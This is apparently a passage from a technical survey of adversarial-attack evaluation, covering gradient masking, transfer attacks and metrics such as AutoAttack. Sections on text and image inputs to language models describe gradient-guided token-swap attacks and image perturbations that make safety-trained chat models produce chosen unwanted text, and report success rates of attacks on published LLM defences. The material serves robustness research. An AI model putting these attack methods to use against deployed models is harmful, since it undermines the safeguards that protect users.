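Gradient masking also occurs in models trained on multi-step attacks. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection that passes the image directly to its output. They trained only the front end, on PGD examples, for at most one epoch with a very low learning rate.

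Without the front end, PGD reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers in the table to about 0%. The table shows the results with the front end, for budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The vision transformer is a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
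|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 97% | 70% | 82% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 88% | 96% | 68% | 79% |
| Gradient attacks from the four-attack ensemble | 75% | 85% | 28% | 48% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 2% | 21% |
| BPDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The front end barely alters the image, so the BPDA attack approximates the front end with the identity function. Each test used only 200 to 500 images, so the figures are uncertain by up to nine points, but the gaps between attacks are far larger.

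Boytsov and colleagues found no numerical errors that would explain the masking, and they don't identify the mechanism. A rapid wave like the one in the earlier example could be the cause, because it can have a steep slope while barely changing the output.

Adding randomness made the evaluation even more misleading. Boytsov and colleagues built three such models from adversarially trained classifiers and picked one at random for every query. A combination of gradient attacks and the Square Attack left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.8%, while perturbations computed without the front ends reduced it to 18.2%. Random switching probably hampers the Square Attack because the losses before and after a trial change can come from different models, which makes them hard to compare.

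A model can have gradients that look meaningful to people and still not be robust. A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Attacks on it produce perturbations that visibly resemble the target class. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless shows that the defence is not robust.

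### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label uniformly at random half the time, and otherwise picks according to its own probabilities. A correct pick earns a reward, and training makes rewarded picks more likely. The table gives accuracies for a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

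| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 2 | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 3.5 | 14.3% | 65.5% |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |

The ℓ∞ results prove that the ℓ2 attack failed. A CIFAR-10 perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so an ℓ2 budget of 2 allows all such perturbations. True robust accuracy at that ℓ2 budget is therefore at most 15.8%, and ℓ2 PGD overestimated it by at least 53 points. Similarly, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48, so true robust accuracy is at most 4.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 or more.

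Other attacks support this conclusion. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, and the Square Attack gave almost the same result for both networks (11.6% and 12.0%). Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples still exist and attribute the ℓ2 result to small, unstable gradients. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network.

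Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason the ℓ2 attack failed. An ordinary ResNet-18 with no defence also kept 46.1% accuracy at a budget of 7, which Zou and colleagues attribute to its architecture. Saturation is another possible cause, though they didn't test it. With ten classes, a network picks the true label with probability 0.5p_y + 0.05, so the average update equals the cross-entropy update times this probability. Images that the network already classifies confidently therefore get the most weight. Training also lasted 2,000 epochs instead of 100. The weighting and the longer training could both enlarge the logits until many input gradients become extremely small. Software that divides a gradient by its length often has a safeguard against dividing by zero, and with such small gradients this safeguard would shrink the ℓ2 step but not the sign step.

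Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave more credible results. The resulting network kept 38.5% accuracy against ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, compared with 25.1% for ordinary adversarial training. The Square Attack lowered these figures to 32.4% and 19.6%. Some of the difference is probably real robustness, but the combined method also trained on adversarial examples for 20 times as many epochs. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only about one point. The network's reported 48.6% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at a budget of 7 reflects another failed attack, since ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255, whose perturbations all fit within that budget, leaves 8.5%.

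### Borrowing another model's gradient

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the target. It can expose gradient masking because it doesn't use the target's gradient. The surrogate only has to be sensitive to changes in directions similar to the target's.

A surrogate's gradient can help an attack even if it only modestly resembles the target's. Suppose the target's loss is roughly linear over the whole budget, with equally steep slopes for every pixel. If the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for a share s of the pixels, its sign step achieves a fraction 2s − 1 of the largest possible increase in loss. With 60% of the signs right, that fraction is 20%. Random signs on a CIFAR-10 image would typically raise or lower the loss by about 2% of the largest possible increase. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradient signs of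 their surrogates and targets agreed more often than chance would explain, especially for pixels near the centre of the image.

An attacker can build a surrogate without seeing the target's weights or training data. Papernot and colleagues used the target to label a small set of images and trained a surrogate on those labels. They created new images by moving the old ones along the surrogate's gradients, labeled these with the target too, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, FGSM perturbations from a logistic regression surrogate fooled an MNIST classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.2% of images and one hosted by Google on 88.9%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

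Papernot and colleagues also attacked MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Training budget | Attack budget | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

When the network was trained with the smaller perturbation budget, perturbations computed on the surrogate fooled it more often than perturbations computed on the network itself, which is clear evidence of masking. With the larger budget, the surrogate gave little or no advantage. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against larger perturbations prevents the transfer attack. But both attacks take only one step, so the low success rates don't show that the network would resist PGD.

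An attacker can also step along a surrogate's gradient, run the target model on each new image, and stop when the target misclassifies one. The surrogate for the models of Boytsov and colleagues can be the classifier without its front end.

Transfer can fail because the attack on the surrogate was poor. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained by reinforcement learning kept 66.9% accuracy on images perturbed using the ordinary ResNet-18's gradients. But the ordinary network still classified 46.1% of those images correctly, so many of the perturbations had failed on the network they were computed for. Stronger optimisation on the surrogate doesn't always improve transfer, because a multi-step attack can exploit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, one-step FGSM perturbations transferred best.

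Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against transferred attacks by adding perturbations from other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken these perturbations by distorting its own loss surface. For an Inception ResNet v2 trained this way, the strongest of 20 transferred attacks raised the error only from 20.2% to 27.0%. White-box attacks with several steps or a random first step still succeeded about as often as they did on the networks with one-step training.

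## Text inputs, where no small step exists

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned during training. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to any embedding in the text. But the attacker can only swap one token for another, which replaces the whole embedding with another from the model's table, so they can't move an embedding along this gradient.

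One workaround is to move the embeddings freely, then round each to the nearest real token. A short step usually rounds back to the original token, and a long one can round to a token far from the intended point. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) cites earlier evidence that rounding a well-trained continuous prompt strongly degrades its performance.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to compare token swaps instead of to take a step. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's entry and a 0 for every other item in the vocabulary. Replacing token a with token b changes a's entry by −1 and b's entry by +1, so the linear estimate of the change in loss is the derivative for b's entry minus the derivative for a's.

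The model's lookup multiplies the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. By the chain rule, the derivative for any token k is therefore g·e_k, where e_k is that token's embedding and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimate becomes

L(with b) − L(with a) ≈ g·(e_b − e_a).

This is the earlier linear estimate with e_b − e_a in place of δ. Here, though, the attacker can't make the estimate more accurate by choosing a smaller budget, because the distance between the two tokens' embeddings is fixed.

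Estimating the loss is faster than measuring it because one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication give the estimate for every token at every position. Measuring the real loss for each swap in a 100-token text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would take about five million forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. They allowed the attack to change at most 10% of the characters, and it changed 4.18% on average to make the classifier favour a wrong topic with at least 50% confidence. An attack that tried random character changes was much less effective.

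HotFlip succeeded on 98.2% of articles after the classifier's ordinary training, 87.4% after training on small continuous changes to the embeddings, and 69.3% after training on HotFlip's own examples. The continuous changes may have helped less because they lead to points that don't correspond to any real text.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

Suppose a vocabulary contains only "film", "movie", "picture" and "table", each with an embedding of two numbers. The text currently contains "film", whose embedding is (0, 0). Moving the embedding to (u, v) changes the loss by

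u − u² + 2v².

The gradient at "film" is (1, 0), so the estimate for each swap is simply u.

| Replacement for "film" | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "picture" | (1.5, 0) | +1.50 | −0.75 |
| "movie" | (0.2, 0.1) | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| "table" | (−0.5, 1) | −0.50 | +1.25 |

The estimate ranks the three swaps in reverse order. It is accurate for "movie", which is close to "film", but has the wrong sign for the two distant tokens. A continuous attack could move to (0.1, 0) and raise the loss by 0.09, but no token has that embedding, and the nearest token is "film" itself.

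### Shortlisting by gradient, choosing by loss

Later methods use the estimate to pick a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate and keep the one with the best actual loss. In the example, choosing by the estimate alone gives "picture", which lowers the loss. Measuring the two candidates with the highest estimates gives "movie", and measuring all three gives "table". A longer shortlist makes up for a poor estimate but requires more forward passes.

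*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which also improves the estimate itself by averaging gradients computed at several randomly chosen tokens. Averaging helps because a linear estimate made at one token gets less accurate for tokens farther away. In the example, the average gradient over all four tokens is (0.4, 1.1). The estimates become 0.90 for "table", 0.60 for "picture" and 0.19 for "movie", so the best swap now ranks first. Jones and colleagues found that averaging worked better than using the gradient at the current token.

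*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and uses the estimate only near the starting token, where it is accurate. It searches for "glitch" tokens, which a model can't reliably repeat when asked. From each starting token, it applies the estimate to the 32 nearest tokens, then computes real values for the best eight. In the four-token example, a search limited to the nearest neighbour would estimate the value for "movie" accurately but would never consider "table".

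*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) saves the backward pass by predicting the gradient instead of computing it. The prediction needn't be exact, because the shortlist only has to contain enough useful candidates and the attack still uses the real loss to choose each swap. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the older approach of choosing swaps by the gradient-based estimate alone, with the aim of making a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy.

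### How well the estimate predicts the real change

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, compared estimated and real changes for a small network that classifies film reviews. They wanted to lower the loss, so that a model training on the altered text would learn little from it. They give three examples:

| State of the network | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.0004 | −0.0098 |
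| After training on altered text | −0.0012 | −0.3675 |
| After training on altered text | −0.0379 | −0.4191 |

The estimate has the right sign each time, but the real change is 11 to about 300 times larger. Part of the mismatch may arise because their formula uses g·e_b and leaves out the current word's term, g·e_a. Leaving it out doesn't affect the order of candidates at one position, but it changes the size of the estimate and comparisons between positions.

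Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) ran a larger test in *ADAPT*, which searches for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to find out what the feature represents. For 50 features, they sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which increased the activation. Improvements were almost equally common at every rank within this group, but the largest ones clustered near the top of the ranking.

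The estimate still has some value, because 1,024 tokens are well under 1% of Gemma's vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those with better estimates. But the estimate gave poor ranks to many improving swaps that used tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. The lowest-ranked of these swaps were mostly punctuation and formatting.

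A gradient-guided search had a modest advantage over a search without gradients, finding a stronger activation on 56.4% of 486 features. The ADAPT method, which combines gradient-guided and gradient-free candidates, did better than the gradient-guided search on 70.4%. The gradient-guided search was also inconsistent, with repeated runs from the same starting text typically ending in activations that differed by 20% of the highest value found in ordinary text.

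Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared gradient-guided swaps with random ones at the same positions in 300 passages. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, the guided swaps gave a higher average loss on all six models tested, by 1.2 to 2.5. The results for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, also show how much comes from the gradient and how much from measuring the real loss:

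| How the replacement tokens were chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 3.92 |
| At random | 8.52 |
| The highest estimate | 8.91 |
| The best real loss among the 50 highest estimates | 11.03 |
| The best real loss among the 100 highest estimates | 11.65 |

Trying only the token the gradient ranks highest adds just 0.39 to the loss from random swaps, while measuring the loss for 50 candidates adds 2.51. The attack keeps the original token when no candidate raises the loss, so the version with one candidate probably made fewer changes, and 0.39 may understate the gradient's value. Chan and colleagues didn't test the best of 50 random tokens, a comparison that would show how much the gradient's shortlist contributes.

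The gradient may also have done badly here because the loss appears to include how surprising each replacement token is, given the text before it. Jones and colleagues point out that the gradient with respect to a token's embedding carries no information about this term. ARCA therefore computes that term exactly, which takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary.

### Tests with a guaranteed solution

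If the estimate is this noisy, a gradient attack on text could easily fail even when a successful input exists. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested this on problems known to have a solution, as Zimmermann and colleagues had done for image defences.

The researchers took fragments of Wikipedia text after which GPT-2 almost always produces the same next token. They put every possible short sequence of tokens in front of each fragment, or a random million if there were too many, and recorded rare outputs that resulted. Each attack then had to find any sequence that produced the same rare output. The attacker could choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test.

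| Method | Tests passed | Tests passed with ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive or random search | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA, which optimises a probability for each token | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The search without gradients created the tests, so it was bound to pass them all, and its 100% isn't a fair measure of its strength. The main finding is that the other two methods scored low. ARCA missed a solution in almost nine tests out of ten, and usually still failed with ten times as much text to work with. These solutions were rare, at about one in a million, and more common ones might be easier to find.

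Carlini and colleagues had also run both methods on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. The better method succeeded in at most 8% of attempts. This is weak evidence of Vicuna's robustness, because the same methods fail even when a solution is known to exist.

### Images as input to a language model

Many language models also accept images. A vision network converts the image into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the text embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any token, and they change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can use PGD.

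Carlini and colleagues did this with four open models, using up to 500 steps and starting from random noise. PGD made every model produce the chosen unwanted text in every trial. They set practically no limit on the size of the change, so the success rate alone proves little, but the changes were small, with average ℓ2 lengths between 0.86 and 3.91. Two of the models were versions of Mini GPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its language model, so the image attacks always succeeded on a language model for which at least 92% of the text attacks had failed.

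So some input vectors make Vicuna produce the unwanted output, but this doesn't prove that any sequence of tokens maps to those vectors. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks might succeed on models like Vicuna.

Weak search probably explains only part of the gap between text and images. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) describes an attack that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and keeps the best one. It uses no gradient, so errors in the linear estimate can't weaken it. Yet each token the attacker chose could control much less than one token of output, unlike continuous changes to the model's internal activations. Choosing one token at a time can miss good combinations of tokens, but a token also gives the attacker far fewer options than a continuous vector does.

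### Gradient, search, learned and human attacks

Two years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with four kinds of attack. One used gradients. Another trained a second language model, by reinforcement learning, to propose inputs that score well. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the changes, and the fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

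These results support the 2023 conjecture, but mostly through methods that don't use the target's gradient. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Another drawback is the number of queries. By their count, one well-known gradient-guided attack takes 256,000 model queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise 20 tokens.

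Gradient attacks sometimes do almost as well as learned ones. Against a defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the learned attack 98%. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so their study doesn't rank the four kinds of attack across all 12 defences.

They did compare search with people on a selected subset of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as a success if any one of hundreds of people solved it. It still shows that successful inputs existed in the 31% of cases where the search found none.

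## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

When an attack fails, an evaluator can look for evidence that the attack is flawed. Sometimes the attack's results contradict facts that hold for every classifier. If they don't, the evaluator can test the attack itself.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
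|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Extra steps should raise the loss further, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck. |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class. |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Even 100,000 random points in the ball should do no better than a search that knows the slope. |
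| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The larger ball contains the smaller one and many more perturbations. |

If a black-box attack or a random sample succeeds on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack has certainly missed an adversarial example. A success rate that stays level between two budgets is weaker evidence, because the larger budget may include few additional adversarial examples. A one-step attack beating an iterative one is also weaker evidence, because the iterative attack's steps may be too short.

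Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not cover every case of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers have nevertheless used the list as proof that a defence is sound. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. They trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255.

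| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD with 25 draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50.9% | Not applicable |
| One noise level per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| One noise level per channel | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| One noise level per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |

PNI's noise seems to add 9 to 12 points of robust accuracy, but averaging gradients over the noise (EOT) shows that it lowers robust accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The claim that PNI shows none of the five signs comes from the paper that introduced the defence. Popovic and colleagues repeat the claim but report no such checks on their own networks. If it is right, a defence can show none of the signs and still fail to make a model more robust.

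The list can fail this way because most of its signs are comparisons between attacks. Noise can weaken one-step, iterative and black-box attacks together without changing their order of strength.

### Comparing the gradient with the loss

An evaluator can check a gradient g by moving a short distance h both ways along a direction u. The slope

(L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / (2h)

should be close to g·u. This takes two forward passes and exposes programming errors, such as a gradient that leaves out one route from the input to the output. If h is too small, the two losses agree in every digit the computer stores and the slope comes out as zero.

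Even a correctly computed gradient can send an attack in the wrong direction. The earlier model with the margin 1 + 2δ − 0.3 sin(10δ) has a slope of −1 at the centre, so an attack that follows the gradient raises δ, although lowering δ leads to an error. The table gives the slope measured over different distances.

| Distance h | Measured slope of the margin |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.52 |
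| 0.5 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 2.16 |

The slope over the shortest distance confirms that the program computes the gradient correctly. The slopes over longer distances show that the gradient points the wrong way for an attacker with a budget of 1. Measuring at both scales also helps when a classifier rounds its pixels, because the gradient and the short-distance slope then agree at zero. For the "day" and "night" classifier with rounding, measuring over a distance of 0.25 along the first pixel gives a slope of 4, the same as without rounding. On a real image, however, each measurement covers only one of thousands of directions.

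### Raising the budget until accuracy must reach zero

The attacks on the saturated ballot classifiers included a budget so large that the true robust accuracy had to be zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough for a similar test, because it can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic model gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%, and if the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has failed.

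Reaching zero accuracy is weaker evidence that an attack works, because large budgets contain many adversarial examples and even a poor attack may find one. The test therefore can't rule out the kind of failure that Tjeng and colleagues measured, where PGD missed adversarial examples barely within the budget. An attack can also get stuck far from the original image and still work well close to it, so a failure at a huge budget doesn't show how wrong the result at 8/255 is.

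### Six automatic indicators

*Indicators of Attack Failure* turns several of these checks into tests that a program can run.

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average among 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over the randomness or over nearby points |
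| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but ended on a harmless point | Return the best point visited |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps gave at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the stand-in model but not the real one | A better stand-in or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

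Before running the attack, the evaluator checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on about ten images, because a faulty gradient or an unstable loss would waste the full run. The evaluator does the next three checks after the attack. If the attack is still failing and no other indicator explains why, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack last.

Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, most of which earlier work had already broken, with 100 images each. At least one indicator triggered for every original evaluation. Repairing the attacks lowered robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. For one defence built from several networks, the main repair was to run 100 steps of PGD instead of 10, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. No indicator triggered for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

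The transfer check also applies to *DRIFT*, a recent defence that places randomly chosen filters in front of a classifier and trains them so that their gradients disagree. The paper reports 74.3% accuracy for a ResNet under a standard set of attacks, but the attacker in that test knew only the classifier, not the filters. The figure therefore measures how well perturbations transfer to the defended model. *DRIFT* argues that it avoids false robustness because it is fully differentiable, but the front end of Boytsov and colleagues was also fully differentiable.

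The unconstrained attack also failed on at least two of ten images for each of six published robust models. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That judgment seems too strong for results at 8/255, since the attack failed with no limit on the perturbation.

An attack can miss an adversarial example without triggering any of the six indicators. In the three-class example, PGD from the centre ends at a corner where the model is still correct. The gradient is never zero, the loss is smooth, the search converges, no adversarial example lies on its path and there is no stand-in model. With no limit on the perturbation, the same search continues until the model predicts class A. Yet an adversarial example of class B exists within the original budget. Random sampling would find it, because the model is wrong on about 3% of the square, but in thousands of dimensions such a region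 can be far too small to hit by chance.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a problem that certainly has a solution. For each clean image, their test works as follows:

1. Draw random perturbed copies of the image, some well inside the ball and at least one on its surface.
2. Pass them all through the network, stopping before the last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a linear two-class classifier that separates the clean image and the inner copies from the surface copies. Skip the image if perfect separation is impossible.
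4. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the clean image.

Every surface copy is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has failed. To pass the test, an attack must succeed on at least 95% of images. The test is too easy if random guessing often succeeds with about as many guesses as the attack makes queries. An evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner copies or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the surface copies, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find.

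Two of the 11 evaluations that failed the test concerned defences that nobody had yet broken. The attack on one scored only 4% on the test, and its code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector that the original attack ignored. An attack that accounted for the detector lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

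For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The attack must first find a planted example that the detector accepts and then one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both times.

One of the two evaluations that wrongly passed had a working attack but gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so on some images the attack corrected the model's mistakes. The test misses this error because the predicted and true labels always match in the planted problem. In the other evaluation, random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

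The planted problem also has only one incorrect class, so it can't expose an attack that chooses a poor target among several, as PGD does in the three-class example. If the test is too hard, a useful attack can fail it, as did four attacks that had broken published defences. An attack's low score is a reason to distrust a claim of robustness based on that attack, but any adversarial examples it found are still valid.

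In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend the simpler check of removing the parts of a model meant to provide robustness and attacking what remains. If the model still looks robust, some other part is probably interfering with the attack. They also advise trying a new attack on models known to be vulnerable.

### AutoAttack and the value of different attacks

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, which earlier sections used for comparison. It counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. The last column shows the furthest each attack fell behind the best of the four on any single model.

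| Component | How it searches | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted difference of logits ratio | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation, using a linear approximation of the boundary with each of nine wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients | 70 points |

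Each of the four attacks did badly on some model, but at least one worked well on every model. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy, while the targeted version left 0%. On a k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack did best. Combining attacks also helps when they are equally strong, because they succeed on different images. On another CIFAR-10 model, the best single attack left 31.2% accuracy and the four together left 29.4%.

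Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 deterministic models and nine randomized ones. Robust accuracy fell more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 of the deterministic models, and more than 30 points below it for eight of those. One MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. For at least seven of the 13, APGD with cross-entropy lowered the reported accuracy by at most a point, while targeted APGD lowered it by 11 to 37 points. Much of the overestimation therefore came from the loss function rather than from too few steps.

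Seven of the nine randomized models also lost more than 10 points. To attack the randomized models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness in the model can make them fail.

### Where AutoAttack fails or only warns

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it has overestimated the robustness of several defences. It left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, but the smoothed attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy almost to zero. The attack designed for dummy-class defences also did far better against them than AutoAttack did.

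Pintor and colleagues also note that AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. An evaluator who computes perturbations on one model and tries them on another may therefore be testing many unaltered images.

The program prints warnings about problems such as randomness or zero gradients, but the evaluator has to fix them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, marks a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do. The k-winners-take-all network meets this condition, but a defence that also hampers random search may not.

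According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, AutoAttack was still the standard tool and RobustBench the reference benchmark in September 2026. Researchers don't always run the full version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses only 2,500 test images, a quarter of the set, partly to save computation. The reduced attack gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy, and estimating that bound from 2,500 images gives it a standard error of up to one percentage point.

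*Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that even TRADES, a widely used training method, masks gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates, so an evaluation at one setting may not hold at another.

### Ranking the attacks themselves

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limits each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image so that the comparison is fair. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. For each image, it takes the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack as the best known result.

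The score comes from plotting robust accuracy against the budget. Let A be the area under an attack's curve and A* the area under the curve for the best known results, both measured up to the budget ε₀ at which the best known curve reaches zero. If the model's accuracy without an attack is ρ, the score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that always matches the best known result scores 100%. If the best known curve is a straight line, an attack whose perturbations are all 10% too large scores 1/1.1, or 91%.

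| Norm | Best average score on CIFAR-10 | A much lower score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD in the ART software library, 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DeepFool in the Foolbox library, 40.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | FGSM, 62.9% |

PDPGD and DDN are gradient attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. No attack scored 100%, which is a further argument for combining them.

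The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. APGD's original code scored 90.9% under the ℓ1 norm, far above the ART version. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before the search reached small budgets. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97.0% for a version in the AdvLib library. The original maximised cross-entropy, while AdvLib's version maximised the difference of logits ratio. An evaluator who reports only "APGD" therefore omits details that can greatly change the result.

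An attack that scores 100% may not find the smallest adversarial perturbation, because the score doesn't account for a closer adversarial example that all the attacks missed. Only a complete verifier can reveal such an example, and only on networks small enough for it to finish. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench as a leaderboard that researchers can keep updating, so a better attack can lower the scores of older attacks.

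### Attacks written by AI agents

Much of the work in a good evaluation is adapting an attack to one defence, and language models can now do some of it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published defences and asked them for adversarial images. An ensemble of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 37% of defences in their original research code.

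In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if an attack more than halved its accuracy. The best single agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of 51 real implementations to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. In one case, the agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable part with the sum of the input pixels. The program ran, but the resulting direction was useless, and comparing the gradient with the loss would have revealed the error. When a gradient existed but gave no useful direction, the agent never found the right repair.

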